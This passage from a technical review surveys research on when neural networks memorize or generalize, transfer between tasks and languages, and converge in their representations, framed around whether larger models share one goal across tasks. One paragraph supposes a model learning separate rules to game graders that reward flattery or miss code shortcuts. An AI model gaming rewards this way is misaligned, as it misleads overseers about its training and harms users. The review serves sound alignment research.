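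Whether Song and Ye's networks learned the general rule straight away depended on their size. With modular division, the smallest networks learned neither solution, somewhat larger ones generalized immediately, and the largest memorized first and generalized later. Extra size sped up memorizing more than generalizing. Song and Ye estimated that a network with about 55,000 parameters could store all the training answers for division modulo 113, but their fitted curves put the point where memorizing becomes faster than generalizing at about 245,000. The change typically came at a size about a third below the predicted one. With the most data, at moduli of 193 or more, no network size they tried consistently memorized first.

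Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, compared the effect of width with that of other settings in 384 training runs. The number of steps before a network generalized approximately followed

$$T\propto H^{-0.27}\,D^{-2.04}\,\eta^{-0.50}\,\lambda^{-0.64},$$

where $H$ is width, $D$ is the fraction of all possible examples used for training, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is weight decay. Doubling the data makes the switch come about four times sooner, while doubling the width makes it come only 1.2 times sooner. The widest networks had nearly ten times as many parameters as the narrowest, and the formula has them generalizing about 1.5 times sooner. Song and Ye's fit for transformers gives a much larger effect, with ten times the parameters cutting the time to generalize by a factor of about 13. Kataria tried just three widths and ran most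 settings once, so the weak effect of width is uncertain.

The evidence on weight decay is also mixed. In Kataria's experiments, nearly all networks generalized when weight decay was 1 or more, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that memorizing is stable when weight decay is too weak. But no run lasted more than 150,000 steps, so some of the remaining networks may have generalized with more training, as Varma's theory would predict. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that too much weight decay also prevents generalization. It finds that adding depth can help or hurt. Plain four-layer networks failed to generalize, while eight-layer networks with residual connections, which let information skip past layers, succeeded.

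### Whether the wider network's method is simpler

A wider network can generalize better without using a shorter method. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) analyses a solution in which each unit adds a wave to the score of every possible answer. The waves reinforce one another at the right answer and largely cancel at the wrong ones. Networks of every width use the same method, but wider ones spread it over more units. This makes the cancellation more exact, so a wide network can be more accurate for much the same reason that a large opinion poll is.

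*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) measures complexity more directly, using the local learning coefficient, which roughly counts the independent directions in parameter space that matter to a solution. The coefficient rose in proportion to width, although networks of every width eventually generalized. If a wide network had learned a narrow network's solution and left its other units idle, both would have had about the same coefficient.

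This result is evidence against inferring simplicity from good performance, as Hubinger did from double descent. It also bears on Wentworth's argument that training should more easily find solutions that depend on fewer parameters, because the wide networks could have used such a solution but didn't. The experiment used a simple network with quadratic activations, so the result may not extend to transformers.

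### How many tasks it takes to learn a general method

In modular addition, the network either stores individual answers or learns one method. In-context learning is a closer analogy to one network handling many tasks. In in-context learning, a network adapts to a task from examples or instructions in the input, without changing its weights. It can do this by recognizing which of its training tasks the examples come from, or by working out the task from the examples themselves.

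*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment designed to distinguish memorizing from generalizing. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. The network is given up to 16 examples, each consisting of eight random numbers $x$ and a target $y=w\cdot x+\text{noise}$, and has to predict each target from its $x$ and the examples before it. The researchers trained the network on $M$ randomly drawn hidden lists, with new examples in every prompt, then tested it on hidden lists not used in training.

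The best strategy for the training tasks is to remember all $M$ lists, check how well each fits the examples so far, and average them with more weight on those that fit. This works badly for new tasks. The best strategy for new tasks is ridge regression, which calculates the hidden list directly:

$$\hat w=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y.$$

Here $X$ contains the numbers in the earlier examples, $y$ their targets, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise, and $I$ the identity matrix. This formula stays the same length as the number of tasks grows, while the other strategy has to store every list.

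When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the transformer predicted as though no other tasks existed. With more tasks, its predictions moved toward those of ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, further training on new examples of the same tasks moved it toward relying on the memorized tasks. Above the threshold, further training moved it toward ridge regression, even though relying on the memorized tasks would have given a lower training loss.

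A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. The usual formula for this design gives about 1.6 million weights in the larger network's layers and about 200,000 in the smaller one's. So a network eight times as large needed about eight times as many tasks before it settled on the general method. Making the small network wider or deeper also raised its threshold, as the spare-room view predicts.

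Storage probably isn't the whole explanation, because making the larger network even wider didn't change its threshold. Raventós and colleagues also considered whether a network with too many tasks might just remember them imprecisely. They calculated how well a blurred version of the stored lists would do on new tasks, using the best possible amount of blur. The transformer did better, so something other than imprecise memory had moved it toward the general method.

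Weight decay lowered the threshold, as one would expect from the theory of efficiency, but it also made predictions worse. Making each task harder raised the threshold only moderately. Doubling the length of the hidden list roughly doubled the threshold, even though the number of lists needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially with length.

*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022) found a similar progression in classification problems. As the number of training tasks grew, networks went from memorizing tasks to identifying them, and then to using a learning procedure that worked on new tasks. Across architectures, the best predictor of how well networks learned was working memory, the amount of information they could carry forward from earlier examples. A recurrent network must fit all earlier input into one fixed set of values, while a transformer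 keeps separate values for each layer and input position. Adding parameters may therefore do little to help a network learn a general method if working memory stays the same.

### Why size can push in opposite directions

Huang's larger networks needed less data to generalize, while Raventós's needed more tasks. The most important difference between the experiments is probably whether memorizing improves training performance. In modular addition, memorizing and generalizing both get every training example right, so weight decay can determine which one the network learns. In the regression problem, memorizing the training tasks gives a permanent advantage. If only 1,000 hidden lists exist, a network that has memorized them can identify the right one from a few noisy examples, when ridge regression would still give an imprecise estimate. A larger network is better able to exploit that advantage.

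The same distinction could matter for goals. If a shared goal and a set of separate rules earn the same reward on every training task, a larger network gains nothing by keeping the rules. But suppose one grader rewards flattery and another overlooks a shortcut in code. Rules fitted to each grader would earn more than a shared goal of being helpful, and a larger network could learn more of them. A network with a different shared goal, such as getting a high score, could also exploit both graders, but only if it could work out what each one rewards.

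### A formula for the choice between loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, give a formula for this trade-off. They trained transformers on the regression problem, a classification problem, and a problem about predicting the colours of balls drawn from urns. In each case they compared the transformer with an ideal memorizing strategy and an ideal general one. The log odds in favour of memorizing are

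$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\ln 2\,\bigl(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\bigr).$$

In this formula, $N$ is the amount of training, and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the loss is with memorizing. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the description lengths of the memorizing and general strategies, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data for each. They fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the behaviour of trained networks.

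More training can shift the network toward the more complex solution, as in the compression account of Marty and colleagues. The network generalizes while the formula's second term, a penalty for complexity, is larger than the first. That penalty grows with the number of tasks because the memorizing strategy lists every task. The formula closely matched the networks' predictions, including in conditions not used to fit it.

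When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the transformers' feedforward layers, which process each position in the input separately, the transformers memorized more. The fitted value of $\beta$ also fell exponentially with width. They suggest that larger models may penalize complexity less.

As an invented example, suppose memorizing takes 10,000 bits to describe and the general strategy takes 1,000. If $\beta$ falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the penalty on memorizing shrinks by a factor of about seven. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the other values stay the same, the network switches to memorizing about 50 times sooner.

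This contradicts Hubinger's expectation that size strengthens the preference for short solutions, and it is some of the most direct evidence for the spare-room view. However, $\beta$ is fitted to behaviour, so a lower value could mean that wide networks penalise complexity less, or that wide layers make lists of tasks easier to build. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of description length doesn't capture how complex a strategy is to implement inside a transformer.

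Wurgaft and colleagues also disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens when there are many tasks. In the urn problem, they found that networks kept moving slowly toward memorizing even with a large number of tasks. If so, the threshold is the number of tasks above which the switch to memorizing is too slow to see, and a network trained on more tasks might still memorize eventually. Raventós and colleagues had checked for this by training their small network four times longer, and the threshold didn't move. Wurgaft and colleagues' account also allows that the switch could never happen if there are so many tasks that memorizing and generalizing lead to nearly the same predictions.

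### General methods that appear and then fade

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh and colleagues had already seen in-context learning disappear during training. They trained networks on data that a network could predict either from examples in the prompt or from associations stored in its weights. The networks first learned to use the prompt and later relied on stored associations, while the training loss kept falling. This happened across a range of model sizes.

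Weight decay made in-context learning last longer. Varma and colleagues suggest that circuit efficiency explains this, since a general method should need less norm than a large set of stored associations. According to Wurgaft's formula, in-context learning fades when the accumulated advantage of memorizing exceeds its complexity penalty. The formula also predicts that the time before fading should grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks, which roughly matched Wurgaft's experiments.

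Training on each piece of text only once doesn't rule out this kind of fading. The regression experiments used new examples in every prompt but reused the same hidden lists. Similarly, a language model could see each conversation once and still get the same few types of request millions of times. Whether it keeps a general method may then depend on how many types of request there are and how much it would gain from treating each one separately.

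### Agents and full-size language models

In 2023, DeepMind reported on the Adaptive Agent, which it trained by reinforcement learning on a very wide range of tasks in a simulated 3D world. The agent had several attempts at each task and could use what it learned in one attempt to do better in the next. Larger networks, longer memories and a richer set of training tasks all helped it adapt to unfamiliar tasks. DeepMind also found that a large agent learned better if it started by imitating a smaller, already trained one.

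Unlike the regression networks, the agent had far too many tasks to store a separate solution for each. Even a network with a billion parameters could store only about 3.6 bits for each of a billion tasks. Under those conditions, extra parameters can improve the general method without making memorization a realistic alternative. The agent learned a shared way of exploring and adapting, but it received a different goal with each task.

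*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tested whether language models follow the examples in their prompt or what they learned in pretraining. The examples had reversed labels, so that positive film reviews, for instance, were marked as negative. Small models mostly ignored the reversal and answered according to the labels' usual meanings. Large models were much more likely to follow the reversed labels. Larger models were also better at using labels such as "foo" and "bar", which give no hint about the task.

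These results fit the idea that a larger model relies more on a flexible procedure that takes its target from the prompt. But fine-tuning models to follow instructions made them rely more on the labels' usual meanings, so later training can work against the effect of size. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues found that even large models had trouble fully overcoming preferences from pretraining. Shi and colleagues argued the same year that larger models follow reversed labels because they pick up more features of the prompt, including irrelevant ones, which also makes them easier to distract. So a model that copies a misleading pattern may not have a better general method.

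### Which variable matters most

Whether a network memorizes or generalizes most often depends on the number and variety of its training cases. A network trained on too few different sums can lose a general method it has already learned. A network trained on enough different regression tasks can adopt a general method even when that method is somewhat less accurate on the training data. Network size usually changes how many cases are needed for generalizing. Doubling the width reduced that number by a quarter in the modular addition experiments, but in the regression experiments, a network eight times as large needed about eight times as many.

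Training time matters most when memorizing has a lasting advantage, because a network can generalize for a long time before it switches to memorizing. Weight decay can delay or prevent that switch. But when memorizing and generalizing fit the data equally well, weight decay may only affect how soon the network generalizes.

These results are harder to apply to a language model because there is no agreed way to count the tasks in its training text. The experiments also fixed what counted as a correct answer, or supplied a goal with each task, so they tested whether a network uses the same method across tasks, not whether it has the same goal. If the same pattern holds for goals, adding parameters would be most likely to favour separate rules in a model trained repeatedly on a few hundred narrow tasks, each with its own grading quirks. The added parameters would matter much less in a model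 that rarely sees the same task twice.

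## Measuring whether larger models transfer more between tasks

A network can learn one general method for modular addition and still learn every other kind of problem separately. Researchers test whether different tasks share anything by training a network on one task with and without a second task and comparing the results. Training on the second task may improve performance on the first, which is called transfer, or reduce it because the same parameters had to learn both, which is called interference. Researchers can measure either effect as a difference in loss or as a change in the amount of training data the first task needs.

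### A law for transfer from text to code

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured how much training on English text helps a language model learn Python. At each model size, they trained one network on Python from scratch and fine-tuned another on Python after it had trained on 24 billion characters of text. They then calculated the "effective data transferred", which is how much extra Python the first network would have needed to match the second. For a network with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the effective data transferred was about 1,000 times that amount.

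When Python was scarce, the results fitted a simple formula:

$$D_T=k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}.$$

Here $D_T$ is the effective data transferred, $D_F$ is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, $N$ is the number of parameters outside the embedding table, and $k$ is a constant. The exponents were $\alpha=0.18$ and $\beta=0.38$. A network ten times as large therefore gets about 2.4 times ($10^{0.38}$) as much effective data from the same text, while using ten times as much Python multiplies the effective data by only about 1.5.

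The text might have contained some Python, which would make the transfer look larger than it was. Without fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well on Python as if their training had included Python equal to 0.3% of the text. Hernandez and colleagues added that much Python to the text. If hidden Python had explained the result, the effective data should have doubled, but it grew by a factor of 4.5. They concluded that most of the effect was real transfer.

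The law shows that larger networks get more help from text, but they also learn more from the text, so they could be reusing the same fraction of what they learned. Another set of runs gives some support for this. Hernandez and colleagues pretrained networks on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages, which transferred to Python better than text alone. The exponent for model size was 0.38, the same as for text alone. If larger networks were especially good at finding structure that distant tasks share, transfer from text alone should have grown faster with size than transfer from the mix, which is closer to Python.

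The law also holds only when there is little Python data to train on. With plenty of data, the smallest networks did worse if they were pretrained than if they were trained from scratch, as though their weights had become too fixed to adapt. The researchers call this ossification and thought large models might behave differently.

These exponents are now mainly of historical interest, because they come from one pair of tasks and from pretraining data that were tiny by current standards. Later laws have tended to describe other variables. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) predicts the loss after $p$ steps of pretraining and fine-tuning on $f$ examples as

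$$L(p,f)=\left(A\,p^{-\alpha}+G\right)f^{-\beta}+E.$$

The constant $G$ is the transfer gap, the part of the difficulty that remains however long pretraining lasts. The formula has no term for model size. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) gives each pair of domains a coefficient between 0 and 1. With a coefficient of 0.3, for example, 1,000 samples from one domain are worth 300 from the other. Since the coefficients can't be negative, this law can describe weak transfer but not interference.

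### Many languages in one network

Multilingual training provides the best evidence about training one network on many tasks, because researchers can add languages one group at a time and test each one the same way. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, trained networks of a fixed size on 7 to 100 languages and tested whether each network could tell if one sentence follows from another. Results improved from 7 languages to 15, especially for languages with little text, such as Swahili and Urdu. Adding languages beyond 15 worsened the results for every language, and average accuracy fell from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. They call this the curse of multilinguality.

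Making the network wider reversed much of the damage. A 30-language network with a width of 960 did as well as a 7-language network with a width of 768. By the usual formula for this design, the wider network has about 277 million parameters and the narrower one about 200 million, so 1.4 times the parameters made up for more than four times the languages. A 100-language network with a width of 1,152 still lagged. The researchers attribute this to its vocabulary of 150,000 word pieces being spread over too many languages.

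The placement of the parameters also mattered. Conneau and colleagues enlarged the vocabulary of a 100-language network from 32,000 to 256,000 pieces and narrowed its other layers to keep the total size the same. Average accuracy rose by 2.8%. The change moved parameters from layers that every language uses to entries for particular word pieces, many of which occur in only a few languages. So a lack of room for details that the languages don't share had at least partly limited the network's accuracy.

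Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied the same problem with 774 training experiments and models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They fitted the loss on each language to an extended version of the Chinchilla formula,

$$L=L_\infty+A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}}+B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $K$ is the number of languages and $D$ counts only the training tokens in the language being tested. They estimate $\phi$ at 0.11, which means that more languages require more capacity. Their estimate of $\psi$ is −0.04, which means that each language needs slightly less text of its own when the network also learns others.

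To train a model on four times as many languages without hurting its performance in any of them, developers need 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as many tokens in total, which leaves each language with about 32% less text. A similar increase in parameters worked for Conneau and colleagues, although they measured accuracy instead of loss.

These figures are strong evidence of sharing. Each added language needs about 13% as many parameters as the average language before it, whereas a network that stored every language separately would need about four times as many parameters for four times as many languages. In the inequality $K(r-e)>g$, $e$ is a small fraction of $r$ for languages. The comparison is loose because the formula predicts loss rather than counting stored bits.

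But the formula doesn't indicate that sharing increases with size. Since $\phi$ and $\alpha$ are constants, a small model and a large one both need 1.4 times as many parameters for four times as many languages. The penalty for adding languages without adding parameters does shrink as models grow. The published figures imply that $\alpha$ is about 0.45, so the extra loss from limited capacity is roughly a third as big in a network ten times as large.

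### What a transfer score of zero means

Longpre and colleagues also measured transfer between pairs of languages. For each pair, they trained one model on a single language, say Portuguese, and another on an equal mix of Portuguese and Spanish. They then counted how many tokens the bilingual model needed to match the loss the Portuguese model had reached after a fixed number of tokens. If the bilingual model needs exactly twice as many, it has seen the same amount of Portuguese, and the score is zero. The score is positive if Spanish helped and negative if it interfered.

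Even at 2 billion parameters, most language pairs showed interference. The average score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Whether one language helped another didn't predict whether it was helped in return.

Larger models had better scores. The improvement was modest for language pairs in which one language helped the other, as Spanish helped Portuguese, and much larger for pairs in which one interfered with the other, as English did with Chinese. Scores for the interfering pairs approached zero as model size increased.

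Suppose a network kept Spanish and Portuguese in separate parts, each with ample room. It would need as much Portuguese text as a model trained only on Portuguese, so its score would be zero. Separate storage can therefore raise a negative score to zero, but a positive score requires the network to use something it learned from Spanish when it processes Portuguese. So separate storage could explain most of the improvement that came with size, and only the modest rise in the positive scores requires more sharing.

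The benefit of having learned other languages first also lasts longer in larger models. At 2 billion parameters, a model that had already learned many languages did better at a single language than one trained from scratch until they had trained on between 144 and 283 billion tokens of it, after which the model trained from scratch did better. Longpre and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach this crossover grows as $N^{1.65}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. Computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the number of tokens grows as $N^{0.65}$, and the advantage lasts for about 4.5 times as many tokens in a model ten times as large. However, if the larger model also gets ten times as much data, the advantage ends after a smaller fraction of training.

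### Why interference falls as networks get wider

A network represents each feature of its input, such as whether a text is in French or whether a sentence is a question, as a direction in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues used small networks to show that a network can store more features than this by letting their directions overlap, which they called superposition. The drawback is that an active feature also slightly activates the features it overlaps with.

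Two random directions in $m$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of $1/m$. If 50 other features are active at full strength, they add squared noise of about $50/m$ to each feature, which is 0.05 at a width of 1,000 and 0.005 at a width of 10,000. At a fixed depth, the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width, so a network with ten times the parameters is about 3.2 times as wide and has about a third of the squared overlap.

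*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses a toy model to connect these overlaps to loss. When superposition is weak, the network represents only the most common features, without interference, and the effect of width on loss depends on how common the remaining features are. When superposition is strong, the network represents every feature with some overlap, and loss is inversely proportional to width. Four families of open language models appeared to have strong superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that loss in such models was proportional to width to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1. It notes that the overlaps were measured in the part of the model that turns its final internal state into word predictions, so the measurements don't establish what makes loss fall throughout the network.

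In networks with weak superposition, extra width makes room for rarer features, which could include rules for rare situations. In networks with strong superposition, the features are already represented, and extra width reduces the overlap between them. In both cases, rules interfere with each other less, so there is less pressure to merge them. This is a reason, separate from storage capacity, to conclude that size weakens compression pressure. But less interference also makes shared parts more useful. A planner used for a thousand tasks has to read the details of the current one accurately, which is easier when they aren't mixed up with details from other tasks.

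### Tasks with nothing to share

In *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how many hidden units small networks need to learn two tasks at once. Each input consists of four bits, $X_1$ to $X_4$. Task $a_1$ is to report $X_1$, and task $a_2$ is to report whether $X_1$ and $X_2$ differ. Tasks $b_1$ and $b_2$ do the same for $X_3$ and $X_4$. They trained a separate network on each of the four pairings of an $a$ task with a $b$ task. Each network had one hidden layer of 1 to 20 units, shared by both tasks.

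For every input, a task scores +1 if the network gets it right and −1 if it gets it wrong. $E_{ij}$ is the average product of the two scores in the network trained on $a_i$ and $b_j$. Wu and colleagues combine the four averages into

$$S=E_{11}+E_{12}+E_{21}-E_{22}.$$

This statistic comes from Bell's theorem in quantum physics, though nothing quantum happens in the networks. Suppose each task gets the same inputs right and wrong whichever task it trained with. If the scores on one input are $A_1$, $A_2$, $B_1$ and $B_2$, that input contributes

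$$A_1(B_1+B_2)+A_2(B_1-B_2).$$

Since $B_1$ and $B_2$ are each +1 or −1, one of the brackets is zero and the other is +2 or −2. Every input contributes +2 or −2, so the average must be in the range from −2 to 2. If $S$ is above 2, a single set of scores for the four tasks can't account for the results.

With three hidden units, $S$ averaged 2.31 over 100 repetitions. The networks usually learned three of the pairs, but the network that had to learn both $a_2$ and $b_2$ often failed, and its average product was only 0.53. $S$ fell to 2.04 with four units, 2.01 with five, and 2.00 with seven or more. It was below 2 with one or two units, but those networks hadn't learned the tasks well enough for this to show that the tasks were compatible.

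Wu and colleagues interpret the result as a lack of capacity for a shared representation. They acknowledge that a single network could never exceed 2, because all its outputs depend on the same hidden layer. The excess appears only when they combine results from four separately trained networks. It means that at least one task's mistakes depended on which other task was trained alongside it. The cause could be too few hidden units or training runs that ended in different solutions, though the steady change with width suggests that the number of units mattered. Two hidden units are enough to check whether two bits differ, so four are enough for $a_2$ and $b_2$ together. But only 53% of the repetitions with four units reached almost zero loss, so training sometimes failed to find a solution that the network could represent.

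Values of $S$ at or below 2 are not evidence that the tasks share anything. If all four networks get everything right, every average is 1 and $S$ is exactly 2, even if each task has its own hidden units. The tasks in each network had nothing to share, because the $a$ tasks depend only on the first two bits and the $b$ tasks only on the last two. The extra units allowed unrelated rules to coexist in one network, as the spare-room view predicts. At widths where $S$ was close to 2, the two tasks' corrections to the network still conflicted on average.

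The researchers found a similar rise and fall in image classifiers as they added layers or channels. In two language models, they froze the original weights and varied the size of a small trainable addition. With four unlike tasks, including judging a review's sentiment and solving maths problems, $S$ for BERT peaked at 2.22 and returned to about 2 as the addition grew. For Qwen3-8B, it peaked at only 2.05. When BERT's four tasks were to recognize paraphrases in four languages, $S$ never exceeded 2. This doesn't show that the paraphrase tasks shared a solution, because $S$ also stays below 2 whenever all four pairs improve at the same rate.

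### Many tasks in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is closer to the question of goals because each task can reward something different. Many agents use a value function, a network that estimates how much future reward an action will lead to. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) argues that high-capacity value functions learn many tasks efficiently. Its method combines size with regularization and categorical predictions, which estimate the probabilities of different ranges of reward instead of a single number. The method's success is therefore weaker evidence about size than a comparison that changes only size.

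A value function for many tasks also has to keep their goals separate. If one task rewards a robot for opening a drawer and another for closing it, the same movement must have a high value in one task and a low value in the other. But both tasks can use the same knowledge of how the arm and the drawer move. A large value function could learn efficiently by sharing that knowledge, by having enough capacity to keep conflicting estimates separate, or both, and good performance on every task wouldn't be enough to tell which.

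### Telling shared solutions from separate ones

Less interference lets tasks share parts of a network without harming one another, but it also lets the network hold unrelated rules side by side. Neither the recovery of Conneau's wider networks nor the relation between width and loss in language models distinguishes these effects. The most informative measurements are those where we know what result separate solutions would give. Separate storage can't produce a positive transfer score between two languages or explain why text helps a network learn Python. Both kinds of transfer grew with network size, so larger networks seem to gain more from what their tasks have in common. However, extra units also made Wu's bit tasks easier to combine, even though those tasks had nothing in common.

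A better experiment could compare networks of different sizes trained on pairs of tasks with a common hidden rule and on equally difficult pairs without one. If size only reduces interference, networks trained on either kind of pair should approach but not exceed the performance of networks trained on each task separately. If size also increases sharing, the pairs with a common rule should gain a larger advantage over the other pairs as the networks grow. Longpre and colleagues' comparison of languages that help or interfere with each other comes closest to this design, but related languages also share words and scripts, so their transfer may come from shared vocabulary rather than a more general solution. In that comparison, a common script made a larger difference than a common language family.

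None of these results shows that larger networks are more likely to share a goal across tasks. A multilingual model is trained on the same objective in every language, predicting text, so transfer between languages can only show that it shares knowledge or skill. To measure whether a goal transfers, researchers would have to change what is rewarded in one task and see whether behaviour also changes in other tasks without further training on them. For example, they could train a model to prefer short answers over thorough ones when it summarizes documents, then check whether it also favours brevity when it writes code or gives advice. Such a change could still come from a shared habit of writing briefly, so the tests would need to include cases where keeping the answer short requires a different kind of action, such as choosing which tool to use. Brown and Young's agents did carry preferences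 from one target to the next, but to test the effect of scale, researchers would have to repeat the same change in networks of several sizes.

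## Looking inside models for structure shared between tasks

Researchers often can't tell from a network's performance on two tasks whether it uses the same internal parts for both. They can also examine its representations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for an input. If larger networks unify more of what they learn, they should use the same parts for different tasks more often than smaller networks do.

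### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. They offer three hypotheses for why this happens.

The multitask scaling hypothesis is that each new task reduces the number of representations that are good enough for all the tasks. The capacity hypothesis is that larger networks are more likely to reach the same representation. If a best representation exists, two small networks may be unable to express it and learn different approximations, while two large ones can both get close.

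The simplicity bias hypothesis is that larger networks have a stronger bias toward simple solutions, as Hubinger also argued. Huh and colleagues need it to explain why a network with a billion parameters doesn't learn a complicated representation unlike any other network's, even though it has room for one. The hypothesis directly contradicts the spare-room view. They cite earlier research on simplicity bias as support, but their own experiments don't test the hypothesis separately from the other two.

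To compare two models, they show both the same set of inputs. For each input $i$, they find the $k=10$ other inputs whose representations are nearest to it in model A, written $N_A(i)$, and do the same in model B. The similarity score is the average overlap across all $n$ inputs:

$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

If four of the ten photos nearest to a picture of a beagle are the same in both models, that picture contributes 0.4. When one model handles images and the other text, the first gets a picture and the second gets its caption.

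Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models using 1,000 photos of places, and grouped the models by how many of 19 image classification tasks each could do well. Models that could do more tasks represented the photos more similarly to one another. They then compared three families of language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. If a language model was better at predicting text, the captions it represented as similar were more often those whose pictures the vision models also represented as similar.

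However, the highest score was only about 0.16, so on average the two models agreed on 1.6 of the ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining difference is noise or a major disagreement. Their results also don't isolate the effect of size, because the vision models differed in architecture, data and training objective, and both comparisons ranked models by performance.

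### Similar models can still keep tasks separate

The hypothesis is about similarity between models, whereas compression pressure concerns sharing between tasks within one model. Suppose two networks both translate French and diagnose engine faults, and each uses one half of its parameters for translation and the other half for engines. If they organize each subject in the same way, their similarity score will be close to 1, although neither network shares anything between its two tasks. Two networks that each use a single representation for every task could still get a low score if one groups animals by habitat and the other by appearance.

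The multitask scaling hypothesis has the same limitation. A representation that works for two tasks can consist of two separate representations, one for each task. Adding tasks rules out representations that lack something a task needs, but not those made of separate parts.

Convergence between models could still be indirect evidence that each one shares structure between tasks. If each large network had accumulated an arbitrary collection of special rules, there would be little reason to expect those collections to match. A strong tendency to reach the same representation would suggest that training favors it, perhaps because it is simple. The models might also converge because their training data is similar, since most of them learned from overlapping parts of the internet.

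### How size can raise similarity scores by itself

In 2026, researchers began to dispute whether the models were converging at all. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two ways larger models can appear more alike without sharing anything.

One comes from width. A common measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA) takes a table of how similar each pair of inputs is in one model and compares it with the same table for another model. For two sets of completely random features, each with $d$ dimensions and measured on $n$ inputs, the expected score is roughly

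$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

Two unrelated random representations of 1,024 inputs score about 0.2 if they have 256 dimensions and about 0.89 if they have 8,192. Real features are less random, so the effect on them is usually smaller, but it still grows with width. Neighbour overlap mostly avoids the problem because its chance level depends on the number of neighbours and inputs, not on the number of dimensions.

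The other comes from depth. Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304. Even if all the similarities are accidental, the highest of 2,304 scores will tend to be higher than the highest of 144.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures. They repeated the whole comparison many times on shuffled data, including the search for the best pair of layers, and took roughly the 95th percentile of the results as a threshold, $\tau$. The calibrated score is

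$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 therefore becomes 0.2. They applied this adjustment to 204 pairs of language and vision models of the kinds that Huh and colleagues had used. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to one another, but found little evidence that the models converge on the overall arrangement of inputs.

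Comparisons between language models and brains have a similar problem. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 studies that used brain scans, several of which found that larger models predict brain activity better. But when Lin and colleagues, in one of the reviewed studies, measured only what training added over an untrained model of the same architecture and dimension, the larger models' advantage shrank or reversed. López-Cardona and colleagues still conclude that similarity to the brain tends to increase with scale, but that scale does not fully explain it.

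### Disagreement about the corrected scores

Two later analyses question Gröger's distinction between local and overall similarity. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, point out that neighbour overlap ignores exact distances while CKA depends on them. To separate the effect of scale (local or overall) from that of distance, they connected all the inputs in each model with the shortest possible network of links (a minimum spanning tree) and counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also increased with model capacity after calibration. When they gave credit for a shared neighbour or link only if the two models nearly agreed on its length, the scores collapsed and the trend with capacity flattened. In their view, models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they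 are.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, doubt that the spanning tree adds much to the local result. Every such tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links the models shared.

Shi and colleagues also found that Gröger's correction can remove a trend that might be real. The correction's threshold comes from the highest score over all pairs of layers, and it rises for models whose features vary in more directions. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the correlation between size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. When the researchers compared fixed middle or final layers instead, the trend kept its direction after the correction. They conclude that convergence in the overall arrangement remains an open question.

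Researchers also dispute how detailed the local agreement is. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may just be other vehicles. With millions of pictures, a vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while a language model's may be a caption about the same make. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections.

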